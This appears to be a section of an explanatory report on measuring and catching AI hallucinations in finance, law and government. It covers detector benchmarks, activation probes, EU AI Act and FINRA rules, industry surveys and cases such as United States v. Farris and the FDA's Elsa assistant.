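Cho and colleagues built their Korean test of 808 cases to measure how well models detect hallucinated answers. Each case contains a conversation of up to eight questions about Korean finance and the retrieved passages. In half of the cases, the last answer is faithful to the passages. In the other half, GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash inserted an error, usually by changing a few words, and people checked the result. Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated.

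| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 | 77.5% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.4% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.8% | 52.0% |

Llama had the highest recall because it flagged almost everything, so its flags don't help a reviewer. All four models are old, and current ones may do better.

The precision figures would be much lower at a bank, because far fewer of its answers would be hallucinated than the half that are in the test. Gemini wrongly flagged about 11% of the faithful answers. If 60 of every 1,000 answers are wrong, it would flag about 50 of them and about 105 right ones, so only one flag in three would be correct. The flags would still be a good basis for expert review, because reviewers would read 155 answers instead of 1,000. If they caught 70% of the errors among those, the share of all answers that are wrong would fall from 6% to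 2.5%. The flags would be a poorer basis for warnings on the clerk's screen, because a clerk may start to ignore warnings after finding that two in three are false.

This estimate assumes that the bank's errors are as easy to detect as the inserted ones, which is doubtful. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 93% of answers to the wrong question when GPT-4o wrote them, but only 68% when Gemini 2.5 Flash did, because Flash used closely related details from the same document. Like any groundedness check, this kind of detector would also miss an answer based on a superseded rule.

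The detectors had the most trouble with refusals, because they had to tell justified ones from false ones. The best unmodified model classified only 68.3% of refusals correctly, and the commercial models tended to treat any refusal as a fault. A bank that used such a detector to score its tool would penalise the tool for correctly saying that no document gives the fee for loans from the acquired lender.

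Cho and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 2,624 similar cases and had it give a reason for each verdict. Its accuracy at classifying answers as faithful, hallucinated or one of the two kinds of refusal rose from 68.8% to 89.6%, above GPT-5's 85.5%. A bank could run a model of that size on its own computers. However, the same method produced both the training and test cases, so the model may partly have learned to recognise inserted errors.

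### Detectors that read the model's internal state

Another way to check an answer uses the model that wrote it. As a language model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers, called activations, that affect what it writes next. A probe is a simple formula that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds the results to estimate whether an answer is right. Researchers find the weights using answers already known to be right or wrong.

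In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested probes on questions about company filings, such as how much a figure changed between two years. Each model received an excerpt with a table and had to find one to three numbers and calculate the answer. The larger of the two question sets, FinQA, has about 6,100 usable questions. The three models, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, answered 60% to 70% of them correctly.

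Asking the same question several times would not have revealed most of Qwen's errors. Wang had the models answer eight more times and called the original answer confident if all eight repeats agreed with it. Qwen was confident and wrong in 19% of all its answers, nearly two-thirds of its errors. The share of answers that were confident and wrong was 14% for Gemma and 5% for Llama.

The study then measured how many errors reviewers would see if they could read only the most doubtful fifth of the answers. It compared the probe with prompting the model to judge whether its own answer is true, which takes more computing.

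| Model | Errors in the top fifth, probe | Errors in the top fifth, asking the model | Confident errors in the top fifth, probe | Confident errors in the top fifth, asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 45% | 37% | 40% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 36% | 26% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44% | 32% | 33% | 22% |

A random fifth would contain 20% of the errors. The probe did better than asking the model, especially on confident errors, although for Llama the overall gain was small. Its advantage was largest when a model found the right numbers but miscalculated or gave the wrong sign. Checking that the numbers appear in the source would miss these mistakes.

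These shares are below the 60% in the invented example, partly because the models were wrong so often. When 30% of answers are wrong, even a perfect ranking can place at most two-thirds of the errors in the top fifth. If a probe separated right from wrong answers equally well for a tool that is wrong 6% of the time, the top fifth would contain roughly 54% to 58% of the errors, assuming the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve. But a better model would probably make fewer obvious errors, and the rest may be harder to detect.

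It is unsafe to assume that a probe would work for a bank's staff tool. Wang tested only models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and the leading commercial models are far larger. All the answers were numbers, so the results may not apply to an explanation of a lending rule. A probe trained on one of the two question sets also did much worse on the other, so the bank would need several thousand answers of its own, already marked right or wrong. Even a probe trained on a model with random weights, which has learned nothing, ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one 63% of the time, compared with 76% to 79% for the real probes on FinQA. Some of the real probes' performance therefore comes from superficial features of the text.

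The bank also needs access to the model's activations. It has that access if it runs an open model itself, but normally doesn't if it buys answers from a vendor. With a vendor, it could still use a detector that compares each answer with its sources.

### What the law and professional rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely on the system too much), and disregard or override its output. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act requires a second person's confirmation only for certain systems that identify people by face or other biometric features.

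These duties cover only high-risk systems. Those listed in Annex III include systems that assess a person's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. A tool that looks up an early-repayment fee probably falls outside the list, while one that helps decide who gets a loan may fall within it. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the amendment that came into force in July postponed them to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, so as of late 2026 they do not bind banks.

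FINRA, which supervises brokerage firms in the United States, has not written a separate rule for generative AI. Its Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024) reminds firms that existing rules, including the duty to supervise staff, apply whatever technology they use. A firm that uses generative AI in its supervision should have procedures for dealing with the model's accuracy and reliability. FINRA's 2026 oversight report suggests, without creating new obligations, that firms keep records of prompts and answers, note which version of a model they used, and have people check outputs regularly for errors.

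The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) makes the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory, since each state sets its own binding rules for lawyers. Under it, lawyers must verify the citations in anything they file with a court. When they use a tool to summarise a large set of contracts, they need not read every contract if they have already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set by hand and found them accurate. That test loses its value when the vendor changes the model or the new contracts differ from those in the test.

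## Surveys and reported cases

Few organisations check their AI tools' answers and publish the results, so public claims about AI errors at work often rest on surveys and news stories. A survey can cover many firms but depends on what respondents know and remember. A court ruling or news story usually covers a single event, sometimes in enough detail to trace how a false statement got past the people who should have caught it.

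### What finance professionals believe

Macabacus sells software for building and checking financial models and presentations. Its press release, *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached* (2026), reports that 62% of respondents believed an AI-generated error had reached "a client or internal decision-maker" in the past 12 months, though the headline mentions only clients. The company surveyed its 75,000 users, but the release does not give the number who replied. Macabacus has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the kind of checks the release recommends.

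Many of the 62% only suspected an error. According to the release, 46% said that an uncaught error had "probably" ended up in a finished document. If that means 46% of all respondents, only 16% may have known of a particular error. Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, interprets the 46% as a share of the 62%, which would mean that about 29% of respondents suspected an error and about 33% may have known of one. The release's wording fits the first reading better.

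The suspicions may well be right. In the experiment with AI-written replies to patients, doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, so a banker can reasonably assume that some errors get through, but errors that go unnoticed can't be counted. Randall's headline presents individuals' beliefs as a fact about firms. If fifty colleagues had heard about the same mistake, all fifty would be included in the 62%, even though there was only one error at one firm.

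Even if the 62% figure is accurate, it does not measure how often AI makes mistakes. If someone sends out 200 documents a year and each has a 0.5% chance of containing an AI error, the chance of at least one error is about 63%. The chance is almost the same for someone who sends out 20 documents with a 5% chance of an error in each. The survey is also about financial models and client presentations, where an error could be a broken formula, so it is weak evidence about tools that answer questions from a manual.

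Randall reports that 85% of survey respondents spend at least 30 minutes checking AI-generated work before it goes to a client. Among analysts and associates, 43% said that AI had made them more confident in their work, compared with 29% of the senior staff who usually review it. Randall worries that this gap makes errors more likely to get through. It could also help, because a reviewer who distrusts a document has more reason to read it carefully.

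### Errors that audits found

Another survey asked about something closer to an observed error. Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026) reports that 26% of executives said internal audits had detected AI errors that had already reached the board or people outside the company. Workiva sells corporate reporting software, so it too benefits from concern about errors. Its sample is described more clearly than Macabacus's. According to FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*, more than 2,000 people in finance, legal, risk and sustainability jobs, including over 800 top executives, responded in May 2026.

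The table sets these results beside a survey of finance chiefs by Wakefield, a polling firm, which CFO Dive reported.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wakefield | Finance chiefs | Their team had come across at least one inaccurate or hallucinated output | 86% |
| Macabacus | Users of its software | They believed an error had reached a client or internal decision-maker | 62% |
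| Workiva | Executives | An internal audit had found errors that reached the board or outsiders | 26% |

The Wakefield figure includes errors that staff caught at once, although headlines could describe all three figures as the share of companies with AI errors. The surveys also asked different people, so the difference between 86% and 26% does not measure how many errors checking removes.

An audit is better evidence than a suspicion, but the 26% figure still depends on how thoroughly companies check. Executives at a company that never audits its AI output can truthfully say that no audit has detected errors, so careful companies are more likely to be among the 26%.

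In the same survey, 84% of executives were at least somewhat confident that AI output is accurate without human review. The headline of Gaetano (2026), *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, omits the "somewhat". If this figure and the audit figure refer to the same executives, at least 10% of them were this confident even though an audit had found an error that got out.

### How companies judge their own systems

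Interviews with the people who build these systems help explain why better figures are scarce. For *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry*, Brehme, Dornauer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 practitioners, each from a different company, between April and June 2025. Their fields included medicine, banking software and software for local government. Ten of the 13 systems mainly answered questions, often from internal documents.

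Interviewees said more about documents than about models. Several struggled to extract text from scattered PDFs and images, and five had trouble controlling which employees could see which data. One described abbreviations that meant different things in different documents. Others found it hard to decide how large each chunk of text should be. An interviewee from a hotel software company called hallucination a significant obstacle and said small changes to the system's prompt could badly disrupt its answers.

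At eight of the companies, staff judged answers by hand, and only two of these had testers work through a fixed set of questions. Most interviewees relied on personal experience instead of defined measures. Two companies used automatic evaluation. At one, the output was either right or wrong, so the developers could test it against past queries. Three companies tracked the number of daily requests as a sign that users accepted the system.

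Interviewees did care about accuracy, rating the importance of answer quality at 8.7 out of 10 on average, close to data protection at 8.9. Brehme and colleagues suggest that companies lack test questions for their own fields because these are expensive to write and soon go out of date.

Twelve of the 13 participants rated their system below level 7 on the nine-level scale that engineers use to describe how close a technology is to routine use. Most of the systems were still prototypes, and companies may have introduced stricter tests since then. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, so the finding that eight of 13 evaluate by hand is not a reliable estimate of the share of companies that do. The study is useful for the problems it identifies and the reasons participants gave.

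### Real cases and false quotations

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled on a lawyer's use of CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform. John Farris had pleaded guilty in a drug case and was appealing a finding that he had played a leading role, which increased his sentence. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload documents from the lower court to CoCounsel, which drafted the brief. Howe worked on the draft for six hours and filed it, then prepared a reply brief the same way.

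The first brief contained three quotations that do not appear in the sources it cited, and the reply repeated two of them. All the sources were real. The briefs also misdescribed two earlier decisions. They said the court had reversed a similar sentence increase in *United States v. Washington*, when it had upheld the increase. They also quoted *United States v. Anthony* as finding no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, although that defendant had admitted doing so.

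The judges first became suspicious because the brief's file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'* adds that the file's metadata listed CoCounsel as the author. The judges then found the false quotations while reviewing the brief, and ordered Howe to supply a copy of every authority and explain who had written the text. Howe admitted that the quotations came from the AI and that he had not checked the draft properly.

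The court removed Howe from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and sent the ruling to its chief judge to consider discipline. Farris, who had done nothing wrong in the appeal, had to wait while a new lawyer wrote new briefs.

Checking that the cited cases existed would have found nothing wrong. Searching each case for the quoted words would have shown within minutes that the quotations were not there, and software like Bloomberg's could do this automatically. Neither method would have caught the false account of *Washington*, because that required someone to read the case. The 2024 test of legal tools had found the same type of error in another Westlaw product.

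Howe did not dispute the facts, but people can disagree about how much blame belongs to the product. He told the court that he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel and had never used it in this way for an appeal. The court replied that lawyers must understand a tool's risks even when it comes from a trusted provider. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cites a 2023 statement by Casetext, the company then behind CoCounsel, that the tool "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters bought Casetext that year and has since changed the product, so the ruling is not a direct test of that statement. The ruling establishes that a specialist legal tool could still produce false quotations after August 2025, when Howe's office acquired it. It is unknown how many other lawyers received accurate drafts from the same tool.

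### The FDA's assistant

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave its staff an AI assistant named Elsa in June 2025. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that employees can use it to work with internal documents. About 6,000 employees used it each week soon after its launch.

The agency's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, told a conference that Elsa "can't hallucinate" because it has to cite documents. According to RAPS's *FDA* (2025), he later said this was true only when staff searched document libraries and the system forced Elsa to cite them. Without the libraries, he said, it could hallucinate like any other language model.

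A month later, CNN published interviews with six current and former employees. According to Gizmodo, three had found Elsa helpful for tasks such as meeting notes and summaries. Three, possibly including some of the same people, said Elsa invented studies. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* quotes one as saying, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system* reports that Walsh then acknowledged the problem and compared Elsa to other language models.

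Both accounts could be true if the employees had used Elsa without a document library. In that mode, it had to answer from training data that ended in April 2024, with no direct access to the internet. At best, an employee who asked about a later study would be told that Elsa had no information on it. Still, even Walsh's narrower claim goes too far, because Bloomberg's first tool also had to cite retrieved documents and some of its citations were false.

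The agency and its staff also gave different impressions of how much Elsa mattered. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, had said it would transform drug approval. NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* reports that he later told CNN most staff used it for organising work. His examples included finding studies, the task most likely to turn up invented ones.

Walsh argued that expert staff would recognise a wrong answer and that several people review anything the agency publishes. The employees who spoke to CNN had noticed false answers, so their accounts are evidence that Elsa invented studies, but not that an invented study affected a drug approval. The accounts also don't show how often this happened, because three complaints are compatible with both a low and a high error rate. If 6,000 people each asked one question a week, an error rate of 0.1% would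 produce six false answers a week and a rate of 5% would produce 300.

Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that senior officials had left the FDA by July 2026 and that it was unclear how quickly the agency's wider AI plans would proceed.

### Reports from professional advisers

Banks and public bodies can also receive AI errors from the firms that advise them. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined a report on AI agents by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. According to TechRadar's *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full*, only five of the report's 45 citations accurately matched real sources. Some citations were to sources that did not exist, and others had garbled titles or attributions.

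KPMG published the report in 2025, and *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of* (Moon, 2026) covered GPTZero's findings in June 2026, so the errors had been public for at least five months by then. The report was a general publication, not advice to a particular client, but its readers had the same reason to trust it as a client would.

Anyone can check whether a citation matches a source, but proving that a language model caused a mismatch is harder because people also garble titles. Still, a careless person would be unlikely to get 40 citations out of 45 wrong. GPTZero gains publicity from such discoveries, so its examples are worth checking, though they may still be correct.

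*Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) covers a similar allegation about work that Deloitte, another large consulting firm, was paid to do for a Canadian provincial government. An official who reads such a report is in a weaker position than the bank clerk, who at least knows that a language model wrote the answer, because the official sees a consultant's name and a list of references.

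### Why public cases cannot give an error rate

A wrong answer becomes a public case only if the user misses the error and someone later notices and discloses it. Most errors probably never become public cases. The Association for Financial Professionals describes a finance worker whose company's controls flagged a confidently worded but wrong AI explanation of a variance, the gap between planned and actual figures. Nobody acted on the explanation, so there was no reason for a court case or news report.

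The table follows two invented tools through these steps.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in a year | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong answers | 60,000 (6%) | 10,000 (1%) |
| Still wrong after staff catch a third | 40,000 | about 6,700 |
| Errors that someone notices later | 400 (1% of those) | 200 (3% of those) |
| Errors that become public | 4 (1% of those) | 4 (2% of those) |

Both tools end up with four public cases, although A is wrong six times as often as B. The number of cases can also rise while a tool improves, because more people use it or journalists and judges start looking for errors.

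The public cases are also unrepresentative in the kinds of error they involve. Most of the known errors in these four cases involve an invented source, a false quotation or a misdescribed study or decision. Such errors are easy to prove, and outsiders can check the references in court filings and consultants' reports. If a clerk quotes the superseded 2% fee, the customer will probably pay it without complaining. Errors like this could be far more common than invented court quotations and still never make the news.

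Incident databases have the same gaps because they depend on published accounts. The AI Incident Database (2026) added *Farris* in July, three months after the court's ruling, and its entry cites that ruling. The database would have had nothing to record if the judges had missed the false quotations.

Calculating an error rate requires the number of answers people received, including the correct ones that nobody reported. The share of recorded incidents that are hallucinations is not a substitute, because it depends on what else the database includes. If a database contains 100 AI failures, of which 10 are hallucinations, adding 100 system outages lowers the share from 10% to 5%, even though no tool has become more accurate.

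A bank can find the total number of answers its tool has given in its own log. If staff report 200 confirmed wrong answers out of 100,000, the bank knows that at least 0.2% were wrong. The true rate may be many times higher, because staff report only some of the errors.
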